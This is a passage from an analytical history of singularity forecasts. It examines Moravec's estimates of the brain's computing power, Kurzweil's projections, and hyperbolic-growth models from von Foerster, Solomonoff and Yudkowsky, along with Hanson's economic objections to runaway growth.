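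In practice, Vinge worked with scenarios. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he told computer specialists not to believe any single grand projection or any trend extrapolation, however sophisticated. He advised them to work out several credible futures, watch for signs of each, and accept that some surprises would fit none of them.

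## How did Moravec estimate when machines would match the brain?

Vinge based his forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but to get a date from that trend, he also needed an estimate of how much hardware a mind requires. For this he cited Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec estimated how many operations per second a computer would have to perform to do the brain's work, and he revised his estimate several times between the 1970s and 1998.

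Moravec came to this question through his research as a student at Stanford University, where he wrote programs to steer a vehicle around obstacles using a television camera. Although he had written them to compute as little as possible, they took several minutes to process each picture, and he often waited hours to learn whether a change had helped. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that he came to the opposite view, and that colleagues found his first estimate of the brain's power horribly pessimistic.

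### A million times too slow

Moravec worked out the estimate in a technical paper, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), and then in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), an essay for the science-fiction magazine Analog. He made two comparisons between the brain and the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories.

Moravec first compared a computer, the PDP-10, with human vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, the eye handles about ten images a second, and Moravec judged the visual cortex thick enough to apply a thousand simple operations to each image. By these figures, the visual system carries out 10,000 operations a second, each on an image of a million points. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec reduced this factor to 100,000 because a computer might not have to apply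 every operation to every part of every image.

For the second comparison, Moravec treated the brain as 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not, and assumed that each could change state every thousandth of a second. That makes 40 trillion bits per second. By a similar measure, the PDP-10 managed about 8.5 million. The brain's figure is nearly five million times higher, though Moravec called the ratio "about a million". Because the first comparison covers only vision and the second covers the whole brain, the two results support each other less than they seem to.

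The cost of an electronic switch had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950. Moravec expected it to fall a hundredfold in the next five years, as microprocessors reached a mass market, and tenfold in the five after that. A million dollars already bought about a thousand small computers, each a little weaker than a PDP-10. In ten years it would buy the equivalent of a million of them, enough to match a person.

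Moravec thought another fifteen years would bring such a machine down to the price of a pocket calculator. But at the usual rate, a million-dollar machine would still cost a thousand dollars after fifteen years, and his own price chart showed a calculator at $5. He was counting on cheap robot labour and further engineering advances to keep costs falling.

### From the retina to the brain

In the mid-1980s Moravec changed his method. Instead of counting the brain's switches, he asked what a well-understood piece of the nervous system achieves and how much computing a robot needs to achieve the same. He used this method in *Mind Children* (1988) and again, with a different scale, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The piece he chose was the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The 1998 version has three steps, with computing power in MIPS,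 or millions of instructions per second:

1. The retina reports edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Matching the whole brain therefore takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

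The second step has the best support, because roboticists had written such programs and could count the instructions. The third is much weaker, and Moravec called it "a risky extrapolation" in a later essay, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. Even the volume ratio is approximate. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre of it would have a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, and a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres would be only 30,000 times as large. His ratio therefore requires a retina with about a third of that volume.

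The choice between scaling by neuron count and scaling by volume matters more. According to his 2004 account, Moravec scaled by neuron count in *Mind Children* and got ten trillion operations a second. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised the figure tenfold. But the 1998 paper gives 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by those neuron counts gives one trillion operations a second, a hundredth of the result from volume.

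Moravec looked for confirmation of his estimate in chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each, so at chess the machine was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about three million MIPS. That is one thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that the champion Garry Kasparov could use his brain for chess at one thirtieth efficiency, and took this as support. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain were a thousand times more powerful than Moravec thought, the efficiency would be one in 30,000, which might seem just as plausible because the brain did not evolve to play chess.

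### From operations to a date

A few supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's figure. He didn't expect anyone to use them to imitate a single person, because machines costing tens of millions of dollars were more valuable for other work. He argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

A personal computer of 1999 was about a million times too weak to match the brain. A millionfold gain takes twenty doublings, and Moravec found that the computing power a given sum could buy had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. He predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS, his estimate for the brain, before 2030. In *Mind Children*, he had also predicted that a $1,000 personal computer would match the brain in 2030, and that a $10 million supercomputer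 would do so before 2010. His estimate of the brain's power had risen tenfold since then, but computing prices had fallen faster than he expected, so the date hardly changed.

If the estimate of the brain's computing power is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the predicted date shifts by the time computers take to double in power ten times. The dates below start from a $1,000 computer that ran at 100 MIPS in 1999.

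| Instructions per second needed | Doubling every year | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^11 (a thousand times fewer) | 2009 | 2014 | 2019 |
| 10^14 (Moravec's figure) | 2019 | 2029 | 2039 |
| 10^17 (a thousand times more) | 2029 | 2044 | 2059 |

A thousandfold error in estimating the brain's power therefore moves the date by only ten to twenty years. This is the method's great advantage, since nobody knew the brain's power to within a factor of a thousand. But the advantage lasts only while computing power keeps doubling. If chips had stopped improving in 2010, an error of that size could have determined whether machines ever matched the brain.

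Moravec knew that many engineers expected chip progress to stop. In the mid-1970s they had warned that components three micrometres across were close to the limit, and in 1996 newspapers and scientific magazines carried similar warnings about components of 0.1 micrometres. He replied that laboratories had already had solutions to the earlier problems for years, and that industry paid to develop them when it needed them. He expected this to happen again, perhaps with switches that exploit quantum effects and work better as they shrink. The engineers of the 1970s were too pessimistic, but that doesn't guarantee that a replacement will always be ready in time.

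Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, compared several estimates of the brain's power. He concluded that the necessary hardware would probably exist before 2025 and might exist as early as 2004. Leading AI laboratories would have it within another ten years. His dates are earlier than Moravec's partly because he did not require the hardware to cost only $1,000.

### Was the brain figure too low?

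The journal that published Moravec's 1998 paper also printed comments on it with his replies. The collection, *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, opens with Hanson (1998), but Anders Sandberg's comment criticised the brain figure in the most detail. He doubted that the retina, which is flat and highly specialised, could represent the cortex, a dense three-dimensional network.

Sandberg first proposed comparing the brain and retina by number of neurons instead of volume. He put the brain at only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten or a hundred times too small. But a smaller ratio gives a smaller figure for the brain, so by his arithmetic Moravec's would be too large.

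Sandberg's second calculation gives a figure a hundred times Moravec's. He divided the cortex into about 100 million columns of neurons, each connected to one per cent of the others, which makes 10^14 links. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal takes one instruction, the brain needs 10^16 instructions a second.

Moravec answered that counting signals is a poor way to measure computation, because the result matters, "not the fuss in doing it". He had counted switches himself in the 1970s. He admitted that the retina might not be typical but said the error could go in either direction. Evolution may have packed more computing into the retina than into other tissue, because sight is important, or less, because the retina has to be thin and transparent.

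Paul Hughes raised the possibility that much of the brain's computing happens inside single neurons, in protein structures called microtubules. If so, he wrote, Moravec's estimate would have to rise at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that his method begins with what the retina does, so it already includes every contributing mechanism, discovered or not. This is a good answer for the retina, but neurons in the rest of the brain might use such mechanisms more, and scaling up from the retina would not account for that.

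### The workshop of August 1992

The same disagreement had divided a workshop on "How We Will Build a Machine That Thinks", which the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held from 24 to 26 August 1992. Vinge reported that most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware parity was ten to forty years away. One minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were already within three orders of magnitude (a factor of a thousand) of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the computers might be as much as ten orders of magnitude short.

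If computing power doubles every 18 months, a gap of three orders of magnitude closes in 15 years, so the optimists were well within the majority's range of 10 to 40 years. A gap of ten orders of magnitude closes in about 50 years, only ten more than the majority's upper limit. The majority's range was itself very wide, because computing power would grow by a factor of about 100 in ten years and about 100 million in forty.

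The workshop is good evidence of what people who wanted to build thinking machines believed in 1992, but weak evidence about the brain. Its title probably attracted few sceptics, and Moravec spent a sabbatical at the company that year. No participant could settle the matter by experiment, because nobody knew what a single neuron contributes to a thought.

Vinge also pointed out that hardware parity is not a strict threshold, since a computer weaker than the brain might still run a human-level mind if its makers accepted a slow one. At a thousandth of human speed, such a mind would take nearly three years to do a day's thinking. Vinge considered this far-fetched, because writing the software would require many false starts and experiments, and nobody could experiment at that pace. He expected thinking machines to arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

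### A small matter of programming

Some readers of Moravec concluded that the hardware was already within reach. Nagle (1990), in a message to an online AI discussion group titled *Building a brain, revisited*, took a figure of 10^14 bits per second from *Mind Children* and compared it with a new Motorola chip that could do 200 million calculations a second. He assumed that each calculation produces 64 bits, in which case about 7,800 chips would equal a brain. In the 1998 commentary, Dan Clemmensen guessed that less than $6,000 of reprogrammable chips could match Deep Blue's power on other tasks, which would leave human-level AI as "merely" (his quotation marks) a small matter of programming.

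Nobody knew what program to run on those chips. An article in the magazine Lingua Franca explained that common sense was difficult to program. Programmers had to restrict a program to a small part of the world, so the best medical program would prescribe penicillin for a broken bicycle. Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence in Poland, told Moravec that speed was necessary but only a small part of the problem. Researchers also had to find ways to represent complex knowledge, space and time. He added that Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would make, but not much had come of it.

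Moravec argued that AI's decades of slow progress were little evidence of what programmers could do with adequate machines. By his account, general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS because the field moved from supercomputers to ever cheaper machines. From 1990 that power doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs began to read text and recognise speech, and robots drove across the country.

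Hanson objected that researchers had long avoided vision, speech and chess because they knew those subjects needed fast computers. They had chosen other subjects, where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, and he argued that success in vision, speech and chess doesn't show that faster computers would help there. Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" by copying only the conscious surface of thought. He said most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous computing power and enormous stores of knowledge. Part of Hanson's objection still stands, since someone or something has to gather that knowledge.

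Hanson also asked whether AI would advance faster if funders dismissed most researchers and bought supercomputers for the rest. In Moravec's simple model, 1,000 researchers on ordinary machines achieve human-level AI in year 20. Dismissing half of them and doubling the others' computing power brings the date forward to year 19, and keeping only ten brings it to year 14, provided those ten can make all the necessary discoveries. Moravec didn't think they could, because progress depends on trial and error and on luck. Hanson noted that if adding researchers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap. The model is therefore incomplete without the number of experiments people must carry out, and Moravec had no figure for it.

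Moravec argued that evolution produced human intelligence in a manageable number of "survival experiments", at most about 10^18 including all the failures, and in small steps that each brought some advantage. Engineers could follow the same path with robots, and could sometimes look at the biological answer. The argument makes success believable but does not establish when it will come. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec wrote that a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade should make reptile-like robots possible. In 1998 he expected lizard-like robots by 2010.

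The retina method assumes that programmers have solved the software problem. A hundred instructions are enough for each detection because people know what the retina computes and have written efficient programs to do the same. Moravec's total allows only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he said was probably too few to simulate a real one. His figure is therefore the computing power needed to run a mind after someone has found very efficient programs for all of it, and nobody had such programs for most of the brain.

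In the 1978 essay, Moravec assumed that software would keep pace with hardware, but by 1998 he allowed more time for software to catch up. He compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills and social interaction among the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within half a century, about twenty years after home computers matched the brain in computing power. In *Rise of the Robots* (2009), he expected a machine with human intellect by 2040.

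David Villa questioned the economic argument for waiting. If $20 million nearly buys a human-level machine, he wrote, $30 million or $40 million might buy one that surpasses people, and the process could then reinforce itself. Good had made almost the same argument in 1965. Moravec's $1,000 threshold makes sense for a machine that replaces one worker, but not for one that can design its successors, as Moravec in 1978 had expected machines to do. Moravec replied that the real cost would be hundreds of millions of dollars, that too few people believed in the result to pay for it, and that within a few years falling prices would achieve more than a crash programme could.

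In *Matter Over Mind*, a review of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books, Roger Penrose (1990) rejected the assumption behind Moravec's whole approach, that thinking is only a complicated computation. Anyone who accepts it, he wrote, seems compelled to agree that faster computers will one day overtake people. If Penrose was right to reject it, no number of instructions per second is enough to match the brain, and Moravec's method cannot estimate when machines will do so.

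### What Kurzweil added

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for machines that read printed text aloud, brought such forecasts to a much larger public. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, credit Moravec with the original work and Kurzweil with making it popular. In his first book on the subject, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil was cautious about dates, giving a range of 2020 to 2070 for a computer that could pass Turing's test by holding a conversation as a person would.

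*The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) resembles Moravec's work but calculates the brain's power differently. Kurzweil took 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each and allowed 200 calculations a second for each connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. Yet he expected a personal computer to reach it by about 2020, earlier than Moravec's "before 2030", because the calculation for each connection is very simple. By his account, $2,000 of specialised chips could already do two billion of these calculations a second in 1997, and 23 yearly doublings would bring them to the brain's level.

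Kurzweil also argued that the doubling would continue because of what he called the law of accelerating returns. Computing had become cheaper through five successive technologies, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and he expected a sixth to take over when chips reached their limits. But five technologies give only four transitions, a small number on which to base a law. Moravec's chart also went back to 1900, but he treated the trend as something engineers had to keep going.

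Kurzweil proposed to solve the software problem by scanning a brain in detail and copying its design. His higher figure suits that plan better than Moravec's, because engineers cannot replace connections with shorter programs if they do not understand what the connections do. But he still assumed that 200 simple calculations a second capture everything important that a connection does. The pessimists of 1992 had doubted a similar assumption about the neuron.

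## Does accelerating growth have to run away?

Kurzweil's forecast for the personal computer needed only steady doubling. For growth to run away, each gain has to speed up the next, and this feedback has to be strong enough. The early texts mostly described the feedback in words and left out how strong it must be, but a short equation gives the required strength.

### One equation, three kinds of growth

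Let *I* be whatever is growing, such as the ability of the best machine or the number of people on Earth, and suppose that its growth depends only on its present size:

dI/dt = c × I^k

The left side is the amount that *I* gains per year. The constant *c* sets the pace, and the exponent *k* sets the strength of the feedback. (*k* is not the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to, but the dividing line is one in both cases.) The percentage growth rate is c × I^(k−1), so as *I* grows, the rate falls if *k* is below one, stays the same if *k* is one, and rises if *k* is above one.

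Suppose that *I* starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of 10 per cent a year, so that *c* is 0.1.

- If *k* is ½, then I = (1 + 0.05t)² after *t* years. It reaches 4 after 20 years and 36 after a century, when it is growing by less than 2 per cent a year. There is no ceiling, but progress feels slower all the time.
- If *k* is 1, growth is exponential, and *I* doubles about every seven years for ever.
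- If *k* is 2, then I = 1/(1 − 0.1t). It reaches 2 after five years, 10 after nine years and 100 after 9.9 years, and the formula gives infinity at ten years. This is hyperbolic growth.

The time that each doubling takes makes the difference plain.

| Exponent *k* | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | 187 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
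| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | 3.6 days |

Any exponent above one leads to infinity on a finite date, but that date may be far away. From the same starting point, it is a century away with an exponent of 1.1 and a thousand years away with an exponent of 1.01.

Nothing real becomes infinite, so one of the assumptions behind such a formula must fail before the date arrives. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made this point about Vinge's Singularity in 1998, saying that a simple "resistive term" can always remove the infinity. He was right, but removing the infinity may not prevent explosive growth. If we multiply the growth in the third example by (1 − I/1000), it stops when *I* reaches 1,000, but *I* still passes 500 after about ten years.

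The exponent also depends on what people measure. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy plotted the strength of chess programs from the 1980s onwards. Their ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms grew exponentially. A gap of 100 rating points means that the stronger player should win 64 per cent of the time. Progress therefore has an exponent of one when measured in computing power and zero when measured in rating points. Nobody has a natural unit for intelligence, so the claim that it grows exponentially means little until its author names one. A claim that growth reaches infinity on a finite date depends less on the choice of unit, because it holds under any change of scale unless the new scale has a maximum.

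### Infinity on a Friday

The first famous example of hyperbolic growth was human population. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a paper in *Science*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois, and Mora and Amiot were his students.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster argued that this may fail for creatures that can communicate. People form coalitions, and in the language of game theory a well-connected population plays against nature as a single player. A larger coalition may be more effective, in which case the growth rate rises with the population. The three researchers let it rise with some power of the population and used the data to find the power. The result, for a year *t*, was:

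N = 179,000,000,000 / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

This corresponds to an exponent *k* of 2.01, so each doubling of the population also doubles its percentage growth rate. The formula differed from the 24 estimates by about 7 per cent on average. It has what von Foerster and colleagues called an "interesting singularity" late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. They used "singularity" in its mathematical sense, two years after Ulam's obituary of von Neumann.

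The error was too large for the fit to determine a specific day. The fraction 0.87 corresponds to mid-November, and the paper's title gave the date as Friday, 13 November, von Foerster's birthday according to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End On November 13, 2026*.

| Date | Population from the formula | Real population |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 1960 | 2.8 billion | About 3 billion |
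| Start of 2000 | 6.9 billion | About 6.1 billion |
| Start of 2026 | 205 billion | About 8.3 billion |
| One day before infinity | 62 trillion | About 8.3 billion |

On the last day, each person would have about two square metres of land. Von Foerster expected technology to keep everyone fed, so the paper says that our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death" rather than starve.

In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern found from von Foerster's papers that an earlier draft had people "choke" instead. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and never admitted how far he was joking. When *Science* sent him a humorous letter about the article, he took it for an attack, wrote a withering reply, and had to revise it in a hurry. But the calculation was real, and so was his advice to cut the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family, and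 to find a way to hold the population steady, a "peoplo-stat".

The formula did well at first, and during the 1970s and 1980s the real population was higher than it predicted. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still ahead at the halfway point in 1994, while IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) dates the start of the shortfall to about 1993. The two curves crossed around then, and by 2000 the real population was more than a tenth below the prediction.

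Population growth would eventually have fallen short of the formula because of biological limits. Four years before the end, the formula requires growth of 25 per cent a year. Roughly a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age, so each of them would have to have a baby every year, and nobody could die. But the fit actually failed because of a slowdown in growth that had begun sixty years earlier. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right", as the growth rate reached its all-time peak in the early 1960s (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026).

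The economic explanation is that rising output stopped increasing the population. According to Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, for about 10,000 years rising output increased the supply of workers, capital and technology, and all three raised output further. Then came the demographic transition, in which richer families had fewer children. The birth rate is now a little under half its 1960 level, about the reduction von Foerster had called for.

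A curve can describe a feedback loop accurately without showing what conditions the loop depends on, so two thousand years of good fit did not indicate that the growth would stop accelerating within a few years. The formula fits the distant past even worse, putting the first lone human being about 200 billion years ago, some eight times the age that astronomers in 1960 gave the universe.

### Solomonoff's "infinity point"

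Ray Solomonoff proposed a similar loop for computer research. He had attended the Dartmouth meeting in 1956 and, as Grace Solomonoff (2026) recounts in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, invented a theory of prediction called algorithmic probability in 1960. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) laid out milestones from a general theory of problem solving to a machine with many times the capacity of all computer scientists combined. Unlike Good and Vinge, he wrote equations for the final part of this progression.

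He let *c* stand for the size of the computer science community, both human and artificial, and *x* for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. The model makes two assumptions:

1. Laboratories spend a fixed sum each year on machine researchers, and the number they add depends on how much computing that sum buys. This gives dc/dt = R × x, where *R* measures the spending.
2. The percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. This gives d(ln x)/dt = A × c.

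Solomonoff chose *A* so that a community of constant size would double the computing power of a dollar every four years. The two assumptions together give:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once *c* is large, the squared term dominates, so growth is hyperbolic with an exponent of two, like that of von Foerster's population. With any positive spending, the community reaches infinite size in a finite time.

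To estimate the date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as a brain cost $10 million in 1985, and that 10,000 such machines, costing $100 billion, would match the computer science community. If prices halved every four years, the machines would cost about $100 million after forty years, and someone spending $10 million a year could start the process. By his equation, growth would then reach an "infinity point" in about 11 years, around 2036. Spending ten times as much shortens the wait to between four and five years, and spending a tenth as much lengthens it to a little over 21. The starting date is far less certain, because the software has to exist too. He thought the general theory of problem solving alone might take one to fifty years.

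He did not believe that growth would actually become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down. The weak part here, he said, was the assumption that prices would keep falling, which had so far depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor. For technologies nobody had yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He therefore estimated only that the community would be at least 100 times its original size after the 11 years.

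Solomonoff's hundredfold figure is less cautious than it sounds. In his equation, the community is only ten times its original size 14 months before the infinity point, and it reaches 100 times about six weeks before. In the roughly one year between, computing has to become a hundred times cheaper, and by the end its price is halving every two weeks. Engineers would have to design, build and install each new generation of machines in two weeks, so the figure relies on the equation almost up to the point where Solomonoff expected it to fail.

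He then imagined a community a hundred times larger giving people the advances of the previous hundred years, from relativity and the motor car to lasers and space travel, in a single year. But more thinkers would not have sped up every test that those advances needed.

The second assumption matters most. It implies that each halving of the price takes the same amount of research, however cheap computing has already become. If each halving instead takes twice as much research as the last, the exponent falls from two to one and growth is only exponential. If each takes three times as much, the exponent is about 0.77 and the percentage growth rate falls over time. Solomonoff gave no reason to expect the difficulty to stay constant.

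In an afterthought, he wrote that his hardware estimate might be too low by a factor of three to ten, but he had probably overestimated the size of machine needed to equal the community by at least as much. Like Good, he thought the parts of one large machine would work together better than a group of people. This advantage could bring the starting date forward, but it doesn't affect how fast research gets harder.

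### Two years, one year, six months

Yudkowsky reached the same result with simpler arithmetic in *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), which he wrote as a teenager. In its opening lines, which Papworth (2005) reproduced in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, he says that computing speed doubles every two years. He then changes this to every two years of work, and then to every two *subjective* years of work. The last version describes a world in which computers as intelligent as people do the research. The first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next two subjective years last only one calendar year, and the doubling after that takes six months. The total time is:

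2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Each doubling of computing power takes half as long as the last, which again corresponds to an exponent of two. Computing power therefore becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year.

The result depends on the first of Yudkowsky's changes. Replacing "every two years" with "every two years of work" turns an observation about the past into a claim that the work for each doubling never increases. If each doubling takes 50 per cent more work than the last, the series becomes 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … and speed becomes infinite after eight years instead of four. If each takes twice as much work as the last, the extra work cancels the extra speed, and every doubling takes two years, as it did before the computers took over the work.

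The series also leaves out any step that faster thinking cannot shorten. Suppose that three of the first 24 months go into building and testing the new machine, and that this never gets quicker. The doublings then take 24 months, 13.5 months, 8.25 months and so on, approaching three months each. Computing power never becomes infinite, but it still grows quickly if the work per doubling stays constant. It doubles 26 times in the first ten years, increasing about 67-million-fold, compared with 32-fold at the old rate.

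Some readers rejected the premise that computer power was doubling every two years. Eugene Leitl (1996), in a message headed *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, wrote that the industry was already in "the saturation zone" and that memory bandwidth, for example, was hardly rising. Moravec's figures for the next few years show that the computing power a given sum could buy kept growing quickly, so Leitl was wrong about general saturation. His point about memory was better, because slow memory limits how fast a computer can run.

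Hanson took up the series in September 1998, in messages that Finney and colleagues exchanged in the open part of his discussion of Vinge. He called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, then tested it against history. If the speed of progress depends on humanity's total thinking power, computers should have started improving faster as the population tripled after 1930. If it depends on computer hardware researchers, the doubling time should have shrunk in proportion as that group grew. Hanson thought neither had happened, and he doubted that doubling the number of researchers the following year would halve the doubling time.

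He asked whether anyone had figures. Moravec's history of computing prices supplies half of them. After the war the doubling time was two years, and by the 1990s it had fallen to one. Progress had only doubled in speed while computer research grew from a few teams into a worldwide industry, so each doubling was taking far more research. Hanson had the stronger argument here, and it counts against Solomonoff's second assumption as much as against Yudkowsky's series.

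Yudkowsky (1998) largely conceded in a reply headed *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*. He said he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, not to make a technical argument, and that it did not describe a plausible situation. Nothing justified continuing the doublings for ever. He still called the scenario pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He then replaced the weak argument with a statement of personal confidence that nobody could check. He said that, with computing power equal to a brain and the resources of a Manhattan Project, he could probably build a mind of superhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

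His better point was that a curve drawn from human progress is a poor guide to progress made by other minds. But if so, the curve doesn't support a prediction of runaway growth either.

### What the economist said

Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Good, Minsky, Moravec and Stent were among those who did not. Hanson made the sharpest criticism, granting that minds might become faster and more varied within a century but seeing no reason to expect an explosion.

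His first argument was that improving intelligence brings diminishing returns, because people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and factory workers improve more slowly the longer they practise. People imagine an engineer who makes herself 1 per cent smarter, then uses the gain to do it again a little sooner. If the first improvement takes a year, her intelligence becomes infinite after 101 years, but only if the task never gets harder. Average scores on intelligence tests had risen for a century without speeding up. Computers had been making engineers far more capable for decades, yet Moore's law had not accelerated, because chips had become harder to design.

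The last example is the strongest because it concerns the loop that was supposed to run away. Schooling and test scores are weaker evidence because a student adds knowledge to a brain whose design stays the same, while a machine might be able to change its own design. Hanson's opponents still had to explain why the next improvement would be easy.

His second argument distinguished a one-time jump in output from a faster growth rate. If calculations suddenly cost less, the world's output rises once. An economy that grows by 4 per cent a year may gain an extra 10 per cent in one year and then go back to growing by 4 per cent. This is a sound reply to anyone who expects a single faster machine to change the growth rate permanently, but not to Good, who expected each machine to design a better one. A long series of jumps is itself growth, and its rate depends on how soon each jump follows the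 last, which again raises the question of diminishing returns.

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (June 1998), Hanson asked what a technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow very fast. He reasoned that people who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save today, so they demand a high return. In his model, that return is about 3 per cent plus the growth rate of consumption per person. For consumption per person to grow by 40 per cent a year, investments must return about 43 per cent.

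Even the worst project that anyone funds must return the going rate. Investors race to be first, so they start each project as soon as it promises that rate, and this competition eliminates any higher return. For example, competitors fought hard to control the operating system of personal computers because they could all see what the winner would earn. A technology that makes a few industries very productive may therefore not change the growth rate, because to do so it has to improve almost every kind of investment at once.

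Bottlenecks make runaway growth difficult. Even if electricity cost nothing to generate, consumers would still pay most of its current price, which covers transporting it. Computers were getting cheaper very quickly, but companies couldn't train people who understood both computers and the business nearly as fast.

Hanson's model nevertheless has an infinity of its own. Let *s* be the share of capital that people use to make more capital, divided by the share of the return that investors keep for themselves, and let *n* be the growth rate of population. His equations then give the growth rate of consumption per person, *g*, as:

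g = (0.03s − n) / (1 − s)

With population growing by 1.4 per cent a year, an *s* of 68 per cent gives growth of 2 per cent a year, an *s* of 90 per cent gives 13 per cent, and an *s* of 99 per cent gives 157 per cent. Hanson estimated that *s* rose from 13 per cent in 1750 to 50 per cent in 1905 and 68 per cent in 1995. If the trend continued, *s* would come close to 100 per cent around 2150, and he concluded that the economy might then switch to a fast mode without any special technology.

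Hanson was right to call this possible but not obvious. He extended a trend through four dates, the first based on crude figures from two countries. Von Foerster's trend fit 24 estimates very well and still stopped holding within a few years.

Hanson's conditions are more valuable than his date. They are a strong argument that computers of the 1998 kind, however fast, would not set off a runaway, but a weaker one against machines that can do everything people can. Nearly every project needs labour, so such machines would raise returns almost everywhere and relieve the shortage of trained people that Hanson gave as an example of a bottleneck. His curve also requires the population to grow at less than twice its 1998 rate, which would no longer hold if workers could be copied in a factory. Hanson partly accepted this in his comment on Vinge, where he expected spurts of growth once human-type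 minds escaped the biological limits on reproduction. Davidson built his 2021 case around the same point, arguing that if AI can replace human labour, more output again produces more workers, and the loop that the demographic transition broke could restart.

### How fast would the world change?

On the mailing list, Hanson narrowed his dispute with Vinge to timing. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would agree that our descendants might become unimaginable in a billion years, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman machine. Vinge reasoned that computers run simulations faster than brains, just as brains run them faster than natural selection does. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up as processors get faster. He objected that economic growth had accelerated for a hundred thousand years while brains had stayed the same speed. In the twentieth century,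 computers had become enormously faster, but growth had hardly changed.

Finney answered that there might be a threshold. All the world's computers together still had far less power than all its brains, but if the trends continued they would have far more within a few decades. Finney's argument was the stronger one here, because a small addition to a large total can't be expected to show up in the statistics. Hanson replied that even after computers overtook brains, the economy might double only every two years or so, and he wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge. Consumption per person was doubling about every 35 years at the time, and even Hanson, a careful sceptic, was allowing for faster change than any in recorded history.

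Max More, a philosopher and leading extropian, challenged the timing on different grounds. He had no doubt that people would eventually build a machine as intelligent as a person, but he questioned whether superintelligence would follow almost at once and whether the world would then change within weeks.

More objected to the first step by pointing out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and that cognitive scientists have not used it to make anyone much smarter. A fast machine might do the work of a research community, but research communities already exist too. He thought speed would make little difference without better ideas about intelligence. The two cases are less alike than they look, because a machine's makers can copy a program, edit it and test the result the same afternoon, and scientists can't do this with a brain. But More was right that people who can edit a mind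 may still not know which edits would improve it.

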